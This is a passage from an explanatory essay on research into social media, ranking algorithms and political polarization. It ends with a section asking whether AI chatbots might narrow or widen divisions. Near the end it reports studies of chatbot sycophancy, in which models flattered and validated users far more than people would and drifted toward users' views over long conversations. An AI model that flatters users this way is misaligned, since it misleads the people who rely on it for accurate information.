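Ro'ee Levy ran a similar experiment on Facebook for *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), using news outlets instead of politicians. He offered randomly chosen users subscriptions to conservative or liberal outlets. The results were more hopeful. People who got news from the other side felt less negative about the opposing party, though their political opinions did not change. He also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to, as Pariser would have predicted.

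The contrast between the two experiments suggests that the kind of contact matters. A politician's tweet is often an attack on the reader's party, while a news story may contain something the reader did not know. Fox viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN also learned from its reporting without changing sides.

### What people see on Facebook

Until recently, outsiders could not see what Facebook showed its users. For the 2020 election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave a group of academics access to its data. The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the analysis, and published the results without needing its approval.

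In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used this access to study all of Facebook's roughly 231 million monthly users in the United States. A program estimated each user's politics, and the researchers classified their friends, pages and groups as like-minded, opposed or neither.

The median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from opposed ones. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more got less than a quarter. Twenty-nine percent of users got more than three-quarters of the explicitly political posts they saw from like-minded sources. But political posts and news each made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw, so most of the content from like-minded sources was about other things, such as holiday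 photographs.

Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues looked only at political news, using the same project's data on 208 million users, and found much more separation. They compared the stories that people's friends, pages and groups had posted with the stories that reached their feeds and the ones they clicked on, liked or shared. Liberals and conservatives were further apart at each step, so the algorithm and the users' own choices both added to the separation. A large set of news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, and there was no equivalent set for liberals. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers rated false circulated in the conservative set.

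They also found that audiences were more separated by individual story than by whole website. Gentzkow and Shapiro's low figures for separation on the early internet came from whole websites, so two people could both have counted as readers of CNN's site while reading quite different articles.

Much of this separation begins with the people users connect to. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with automated Twitter accounts that had no political preferences and each began by following a different news source. What the accounts saw later depended strongly on those first connections, and the researchers found no consistent political bias in the feed. Users also separate themselves by blocking others. In the experiments described in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, automated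 accounts with visible politics followed real users, who were more likely to block the accounts whose politics opposed their own.

Nyhan and colleagues then tested whether seeing less from like-minded sources would help. For three months around the election, they had Facebook reduce this content in the feeds of half of 23,377 volunteers. It fell to 36.2 percent of what they saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the other volunteers. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear politics, so the share from sources with opposing politics rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent.

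The volunteers' attitudes hardly changed. On seven of eight measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. The eighth estimate was also small, but less precise. The volunteers also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers didn't test what would happen if a feed became more one-sided, because they thought it would be unethical.

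### Leaving Facebook

Changing a feed tests one part of a platform. Several teams have tested the whole thing by paying people to deactivate their accounts.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They were happier but knew less about the news.

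A larger team that included some of the same economists worked with Meta to study the 2020 presidential election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) offered a random 27 percent of their volunteers $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

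Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, ran a trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They chose the week in July 2019 when the country commemorated the genocide at Srebrenica, expecting that people who left Facebook would avoid the arguments there and feel warmer toward other ethnic groups. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, paid French users €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election.

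The table gives the effects of leaving in standard deviations. A minus sign means less polarization.

| Trial | People | Time away | Disagreement on issues | Hostility toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2018, Facebook | 2,897 | 4 weeks | −0.10 | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| United States 2020, Facebook | 19,857 | 5 extra weeks | Between −0.04 and +0.04 | −0.03 (borderline) |
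| United States 2020, Instagram | 15,585 | 5 extra weeks | Between −0.04 and +0.04 | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina 2019, Facebook | 353 | 1 week | Not measured | +0.24 (toward other ethnic groups) |
| France 2022, Facebook | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | Not measured | Near zero (toward parties, ideological groups and immigrants) |

The American effects on hostility are small, but they may still matter because the yearly trend they might explain is also small. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would undo about a year and a half of that growth. The estimate for Facebook is close to zero, but it is compatible with anything from no effect to one that would undo about three years of growth.

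Leaving Facebook reduced disagreement on issues in 2018 but not in 2020. Allcott and colleagues suggest that this is because people encounter politics everywhere during a presidential election. In 2020, people who stayed on Facebook reported getting political information about 26 times a week, and leaving reduced that by only about one time a week. The results may also differ because the two surveys asked about different issues.

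In all four countries where researchers have run such trials, people who left seem to have learned less about current events, though the evidence from Cyprus is weak. People who go on Facebook to see their friends also come across the news, and most don't look for it elsewhere when they leave. Prior described similar incidental exposure to news on network television. In the 2020 trial, people who left also became slightly less likely to believe some false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but the effect was too small to be certain. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) describes the experimental evidence as mixed.

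### When the neighbors are the echo chamber

People in Bosnia who left Facebook ended up thinking worse of other ethnic groups, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They rated these groups lower on a feeling thermometer and seemed less willing to cooperate with them.

Asimovic and colleagues think the harm came from what people did instead of using Facebook. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, in a week when families talk about the war. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, that meant hearing only one side's memories. On Facebook they might have seen posts by people from the other groups, since the groups speak much the same language. When the researchers divided the participants by town, they found that leaving did harm in the more ethnically uniform towns and made no difference in mixed ones.

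This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had not planned the comparison of towns, and splitting 353 people in two leaves small groups. More people also dropped out after learning they would have to leave Facebook than after learning they could stay, which might have made the groups different.

*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the Bosnian trial in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country. Leaving Facebook had no clear effect overall. Among the 2021 participants, the effect depended on how mixed their offline surroundings were, as it had in Bosnia.

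Arceneaux and colleagues combined the earlier trials with their own and estimated an average effect on polarization of about zero. That average is hard to interpret because it mixes American partisans, who may have become a little less hostile, with Bosnians, who became more hostile. If the explanation for the Bosnian result is right, the effect of leaving social media depends on whether a person's feed is more or less one-sided than their offline conversations, so there is no reason to expect the same effect everywhere.

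Midway through the French trial, only a little over a third of the people who were supposed to be off Facebook reported that they had not looked at it at all. The survey firm checked the accounts, so some people may have misunderstood the question. If the answers were accurate, the trial measured the effect of using Facebook less, which should be smaller than the effect of leaving.

### Whole countries

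Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades and found that affective polarization rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six. Internet use grew enormously in all twelve, which suggests that social media does not polarize every society it enters.

This shows that social media alone isn't enough to increase polarization, but it could still have added to polarization in countries where something else was reducing it. It might also increase polarization more in countries already divided between two large parties. In an earlier version of the comparison, which covered nine countries, the five where polarization fell all spent more public money per person on public broadcasting than three of the countries where it rose. This might mean that older media also affect polarization, but with so few countries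 it could easily be a coincidence.

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied how political attitudes changed as 3G networks, which made it practical to use the internet on a phone, reached different regions at different times. They combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As 3G reached a region, people's approval of their government fell, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties were unaffected.

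These are large effects on politics but not necessarily on opinion diversity, since trust in the government may have fallen by a similar amount for everyone. Some of the loss of trust was also justified, because people with 3G became more aware of real corruption. And 3G gave people access to the whole internet, so the study can't isolate the effect of social media.

Facebook arrived suddenly in Myanmar in the 2010s, and many people blamed it for violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025), in *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, studied how Facebook's arrival affected intolerance and concluded that social media was not enough to explain it. Facebook could still have contributed to the violence, since a medium can help to organize or encourage a minority of attackers without changing what the average user thinks, as with radio in Rwanda.

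The broadest summary of the research is more pessimistic. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 articles in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*. Most of the articles on polarization linked digital media to greater polarization, and the studies that could identify a cause mostly found the same. But most of the articles were correlational, and people who are already hostile to the other party may simply spend more time arguing online. The review was also published in 2022, before the large American trials with Meta and the French trial found little effect.

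### Why a trial can miss what a country feels

Four papers from the Meta project came out in 2023, including experiments that changed how feeds were ranked. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms did not, on their own, cause harmful polarization. Meta had an obvious interest in this reading, and the claim is stronger than such trials can support.

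A trial takes one person off a platform that everyone around them still uses. Suppose that social media has made Americans 5 points more hostile toward the other party than they would be if it had never existed. Suppose also that 1 point comes from looking at their own feeds, and the other 4 come from politicians who perform for an online audience, journalists who report online quarrels, and friends who repeat them. Someone who left Facebook for a month would avoid only the first point. The trial would correctly find an effect of 1 point, but the effect on the country would be 5 points.

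The trial's short length causes a similar problem. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and opinions formed over a decade may not fade in five weeks. Many also knew they would soon be back, so they had little reason to develop new habits. But short trials can also exaggerate effects, because people who have just lost their usual source of news may know less for a few weeks and then find another.

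Arceneaux and colleagues suggest getting groups of friends to leave together, which would capture some of the influence people have on each other. Facebook's early growth offered a natural experiment on a larger scale, because the site opened to one American college after another from 2004, so whole campuses joined at about the same time while others waited. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this roll-out to study students' mental health, which got worse, but they did not study students' politics.

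## Social media: what ranking by engagement does

People who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts, their groups and the feed's algorithm all at once, so the deactivation trials can't show what the algorithm does by itself. Other researchers have studied the algorithm separately, by comparing ranked feeds with unranked ones or by changing the order of posts for people who keep using the platform.

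### How platforms rank posts

Before platforms had ranking algorithms, users saw posts from the accounts they followed, with the newest first. Most platforms now use engagement ranking. When someone opens the app, the platform gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from accounts they might like. A program trained on past behavior then estimates how likely this person is to react to each post in various ways. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter was predicting ten kinds of reaction in April 2023. These included replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The platform gives each kind of reaction a weight and adds up the results:

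score = sum of (weight of each reaction × predicted chance of that reaction)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose a platform has to order two posts, a photograph of a new park and an insult aimed at one party's voters. All the numbers here are invented:

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for the photograph | Chance for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 8% |
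| Share | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Read for two minutes | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| **Score** | | **0.55** | **1.30** |

At most 22 people in 100 would react to the insult, and 30 would like the photograph, but the insult scores more than twice as high. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If every reaction had a weight of 1, the photograph would score 0.34 and the insult 0.22, so the company's choice of weights can determine which post people see first.

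Network television had the opposite incentive. Advertisers paid about the same for a bored viewer as for a fascinated one, so a program that many people could tolerate was worth more than one that a few people felt strongly about.

### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts however their feed is ordered. To separate the algorithm's influence from users' choices of whom to follow, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, shuffled together.

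The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile toward political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. The biggest difference was in anger, which was higher by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. The selected tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers feel happier and less angry, because Twitter wanted readers to come back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

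For each tweet, the users said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they liked the algorithm's selections very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent is a poor guide to which political posts people want.

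Ranking by what people say they want might also have drawbacks. When the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets that way, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to move up.

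### Experiments on real feeds

The users in this audit reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within the hour. To test for longer effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for days or months and survey them afterward. The main experiments, all in the United States, are these:

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Users | Length | Hostility toward the other party | Political opinions |
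|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | About 23,000 | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | Fell by 2.1 points out of 100 | Not reported |
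| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts added | 529 | 1 week | Rose by 2.5 points out of 100 | Not reported |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The number of users includes those whose feeds stayed the same for comparison.

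### Meta's feeds in 2020

Some critics of Facebook, including former employee Frances Haugen, had suggested going back to chronological feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the idea in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), part of the project in which Meta gave academics access to its platforms. From late September to late December 2020, they showed a random group of users the newest posts first.

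These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's algorithm had evidently been limiting some of this material. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or other key attitudes.

In a second experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from people's feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Resharing carries posts beyond their authors' followers, so many people suspected that it spread extreme views. Without reshares, people saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about current events, but their opinions did not measurably change. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA,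 2023), Guess concluded that algorithms and resharing "substantially shape people's experience" but found little evidence that they affect attitudes or behavior outside the platforms.

The third experiment, in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources, hardly changed how much hostility people saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of the feed, or about one fewer a day, so the experiment could not have shown whether hostile posts polarize people. The researchers also warn that removing like-minded content may reduce polarization less than adding such content would increase it.

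### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly changed how much hostility participants saw on X, formerly Twitter. They didn't need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. Posts that expressed at least four were marked as hostile.

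The trial ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. All participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, others had hostile posts added, and comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Pushing posts down removed 91 percent of the hostile posts people would have seen. Adding posts that matched the participant's politics increased hostile posts by 23 percent.

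On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals at least three years' growth in American affective polarization. They found no difference in these effects between Democrats and Republicans.

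Both estimates are imprecise. The uncertainty range for the first is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the second is no more precise. But the two changes moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect. How long the effect lasts is less clear, because participants took the final survey the day after the trial ended. During the trial, people also reported less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts and more anger when they saw more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

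In the experiment, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues therefore suspect that engagement ranking amplifies hostility mainly by amplifying political posts, a large share of which are hostile. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which the political tweets that the algorithm selected were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. X may have changed its algorithm between the two studies, or the two methods of classifying posts may have measured different things.

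### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once. They asked 4,965 people which feed they normally used, then paid each to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which was X's default.

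People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on questions in the news. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
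- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching in the other direction changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt toward the parties.

A browser extension recorded what some participants would have seen on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common on the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3 percent. Ranking raised the share of posts by political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 percent and lowered the share by news organizations from 26.7 to 11.3 percent.

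Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more accounts of conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, their feeds would have contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who had used the ranked feed for years presumably already followed similar accounts, so many of those accounts remained in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off.

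People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusual. They were somewhat older and more educated, and had changed the default setting. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from only 1,206 people.

The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. That would have widened the partisan gap on these issues, but the sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably.

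### The dispute over the Meta studies

Facebook used a temporary algorithm for part of the 2020 experiments. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with this temporary algorithm without reporting the changes. Readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protected users from misinformation.

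Using a different set of Meta's data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. In the experiment, untrustworthy content was 41 percent less common on the ranked feed than on the chronological one (the same difference as the 69 percent above, but measured relative to the chronological feed). If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 percent fall and were in force throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, roughly half the reduction found in the experiment.

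This calculation is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that misinformation may have surged after the election, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24 percent suggests. Meta has not published the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes.

Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta also funded the study. UCD, one critic's university, notes that Meta supplied twelve of the co-authors, although the company had no right to block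 publication.

The criticism mainly limits the study's finding on polarization to the algorithm that was tested. The study compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one and found no effect on attitudes. Facebook's ordinary feed might have had an effect, but the critics did not measure attitudes, so their data can't show that it did.

### Why the experiments disagree

The emergency measures can't explain all the differences between Meta's platforms and X, because people also see different things on them. Politics made up about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, but 32 percent of what participants in the experiment on hostile posts saw on X, and a third of those political posts were hostile. That experiment excluded people who saw hardly any politics. Reordering a feed that is mostly family news is less likely to affect anyone's politics. Facebook's algorithm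 also showed people less politics than a chronological feed, while X's showed them slightly more.

The timing was different too. In autumn 2020, Americans were hearing about the election everywhere, and most had made up their minds about the candidates. In summer 2023, the investigations into Trump were still producing news, and people may have been more willing to change their opinions about the investigations than about the parties.

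This may also be why the X algorithm changed opinions but not affective polarization. How people feel about a party reflects years of experience, while their view of a recent indictment may depend on the last few things they read. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings toward the other party on X in only a week, but they changed the amount of hostility people saw much more than switching between X's own feeds would have.

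Finally, the Meta experiments removed or reordered content for people who had been using the ranked feed for years. If the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed, a chronological feed would have preserved much of that influence. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why leaving Facebook reduced polarization in the 2018 trial, while reordering the feed in 2020 did not. Their own evidence comes from X, though, and nobody has tested the effect of switching on Facebook's algorithm for people who have never used a ranked feed there.

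### Loud voices and ordinary opinions

Even if ranking changes nobody's mind, it can make a population look more divided than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 users have moderate views and post once a month, while the other 20 have extreme views and post every day. In a thirty-day month, the moderates write 80 posts and the extremists write 600, which is 88 percent of the total. If the algorithm shows each extreme post twice as often as each moderate one, posts by those 20 users make up 94 percent of what people see.

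The views people see on social media have then diverged without their own views doing so. William Brady and colleagues found that people overestimate how much outrage others feel online, and that this inflates their beliefs about hostility between groups. Someone who thinks the other party consists of extremists may start to dislike it, so the misperception can increase affective polarization without changing anyone's position on taxes or abortion.

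Ranking also affects what people write. As Milli and colleagues point out, users who learn that angry posts get attention may write more of them, and these posts then also appear in chronological feeds. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one would miss this effect, because it adds angry posts to both.

But when Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on misinformation, they found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was generally low, and that a small fringe of people who were looking for such content saw most of it. Later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extremist channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers there step by step.

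### Did social media reveal opinions that already existed?

If much of the audience for extreme views was looking for them, algorithms may be getting too much of the blame. The philosopher Dan Williams argues this in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), against the usual account that ranking algorithms amplify sensational content and manipulate people into believing it. He thinks social media mainly let people publish opinions, including culturally conservative and populist ones, that were already popular but that editors, broadcasters and other elites had kept out of public debate, often for good reason. Once people saw how many others shared these opinions, they came to seem normal, and populist politicians benefited.

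On Williams's account, social media made it easier to publish, much as the early printing press did, and the range of published views grew before any change in what people believed. Network television gives his account some support, because the newscasts of the 1960s covered a much narrower range of opinion than polls found among their viewers. His account also fits the finding that populist parties in Europe gained votes as mobile internet arrived, though the finding would fit equally well if social media had persuaded people.

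The experiments on X are harder for him to explain. Anyone can post on a chronological feed, so it already lacks the old gatekeepers. Adding the algorithm still moved people's opinions within seven weeks, which the removal of gatekeepers alone would not explain. The algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organizations by more than half, so the company's software reduced the role of traditional media further than users had by choosing whom to follow. The Twitter users in the audit preferred the political tweets in their chronological feeds to the ones the algorithm selected.

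Williams could reply that these effects are small compared with the effect of letting millions of people publish. That may be true, but no experiment has measured the larger effect, since researchers can't bring back the old gatekeepers for a randomly chosen part of the population. Surveys offer an indirect check, because if social media only revealed existing opinions, Americans' answers to anonymous surveys should not have moved apart as it spread. Young and colleagues found that Americans' policy views did move apart after 2008, so some opinions changed, whether or not social media was the cause.

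## Language models compared with earlier media

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and most people know them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) gathers recent figures on their use. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google more than a billion monthly users for Gemini. In 2026 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one every day. The most common use was searching for information, at 42 percent of adults.

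These figures don't measure how often people ask about politics or whether they believe the answers. But in 2026 several writers argued that chatbots would bring people's views closer together, as network television may have done.

### The case for convergence

Matthews starts from the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. People on X disagreed about whether she had been trying to run him over, and some asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the argument. Matthews says that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini give similar answers because companies train them in similar ways on much the same text. Unlike a social media feed, a chatbot behaves much the same way for everyone until they give it some context, and he thinks few people give it much.

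In March 2026 Dan Williams wrote that social media had democratized information and that language models "technocratise" it. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his claim that they "shift influence back towards expert opinion". He argues that AI companies hope to get rich by selling expert-level intelligence, and that a model that gave false or partisan answers would be worth less and might get them sued. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, Williams also thinks people resent experts who talk down to them, while a chatbot can patiently answer their particular questions for as long as they like. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks a change in immigration policy would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media would.

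In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, the historian Stephen Mihm (2026) compares chatbots to television, describing the chatbot as "something like a digital Walter Cronkite". He says people who once clicked through search results until they found something they liked now accept a single summary. He also thinks convergence is inevitable, because a model produces the most probable answer given its training text, which moves its answers to the middle.

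That last step is doubtful. If half the texts on a subject take position 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and half take position 8, the most probable answer is 2 or 8, not 5. Which of the two is more probable depends on the words that came before, including the user's. If chatbots give moderate answers, this is more likely because companies train them to, as Williams's commercial argument would suggest.

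### The Financial Times simulation

Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tried to measure the effect. He took opinions on policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and tested how chatbots would shape conversations about them. Grok's answers pulled toward the center-right and those of GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek toward the center-left, but on average all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. Conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism, are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole, but the chatbots almost never agreed with them.

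No real people changed their minds in this test. According to a critical article in UnHerd, the users were themselves language models, and Burn-Murdoch told half of them what to believe, based on the survey. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If that description is right, the formula does a lot of the work. Take a right-wing user at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a left-wing user at 1, so that the gap between them is 8:

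| Chatbot's answer to the right-wing and left-wing user | Right-wing user ends at | Left-wing user ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to both | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 and 4 (each uses a chatbot that leans slightly their way) | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 7 and 3 (halfway toward the user) | 8.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 9 and 1 (the user's own view) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 and 0 (more extreme than the user) | 9.2 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

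Burn-Murdoch's simulation assumes that every user moves 20 percent of the way toward the chatbot's answer, so the gap between users can grow only if the answers are further apart than the users already were. The 20 percent figure affects the size of the change but not its direction. The simulation therefore tests whether chatbots' answers are more moderate than the opinions of committed partisans, and Burn-Murdoch found that they are. It can't show whether the answers would persuade anyone.

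UnHerd makes a strong objection to the 20 percent weight itself. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study of persuasion in *Science*, but the researchers had instructed their models to persuade people, and UnHerd says the study doesn't support a shift that large for every user. Someone who asks an ordinary question might move much less, or might move away from the answer, as some Republicans did when researchers paid them to follow Democrats on Twitter. The formula also gives absurd results for repeated use. After ten conversations with a chatbot that always answered 5, the gap of 8 would shrink to less than 1.

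UnHerd is less fair in accusing Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. He reports in his column that the result held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. But a simulated user in a short test may draw less flattery than a real one does over several months.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects to the survey data. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the questions were designed to separate Democrats from Republicans, and that the far-left position in the charts was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, many of the people shown as hardliners were ordinary party supporters. Drawing them toward the center would still narrow the partisan gap, but it would be little evidence of how chatbots affect radicals. The post also points out that opinions in Burn-Murdoch's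 charts remained polarized even after the chatbots' nudges.

### Answers that follow the user

The row of the table closest to reality depends on how far a chatbot's answers follow the user's own views. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured this for ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They first asked neutral questions from national election surveys. They then reworded the questions (for example, from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants"), added an assumption one side would make, or described the user.

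Changing only the contested words moved the answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of the paired questions for models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three that companies keep private. Assumptions built into the question moved answers by 1.14 points, though part of that figure reflects whether the model agreed with the assumption. Answers also shifted toward the user's side when the user was described as liberal or conservative, which had a much larger effect than the user's race, gender, age or education.

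Two people at opposite ends of a five-point scale are 4 points apart. If each asked a language model a question in their own side's vocabulary, the answers would differ by less than 1 point on average. The answers lean toward each user's side, but they are much closer together than the users are. This fits the upper rows of the table and supports Burn-Murdoch's main finding.

Longer use could change this. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) had four models argue with simulated users for five turns, and the models accepted more of the users' arguments as the conversations went on. Many chatbots also now remember facts about a user between conversations. *MemBubble* (2026) found that such memory makes a model's answers to open-ended questions less varied. Its tests used fixed histories, so they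 can't show what happens as a user and a chatbot keep adapting to each other. Memory could make the answers one person gets more like each other and less like the answers other people get.

Matthews's biggest doubt is sycophancy. He suspects that it becomes dangerous only for a minority of users who have given a chatbot a lot of context, and that lawsuits will push companies to reduce it. But users seem to like it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Myra Cheng and others in which sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50 percent more than other people judging the same situation did. Users trusted these chatbots more than less flattering ones and preferred them.

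### Few suppliers, but no single program

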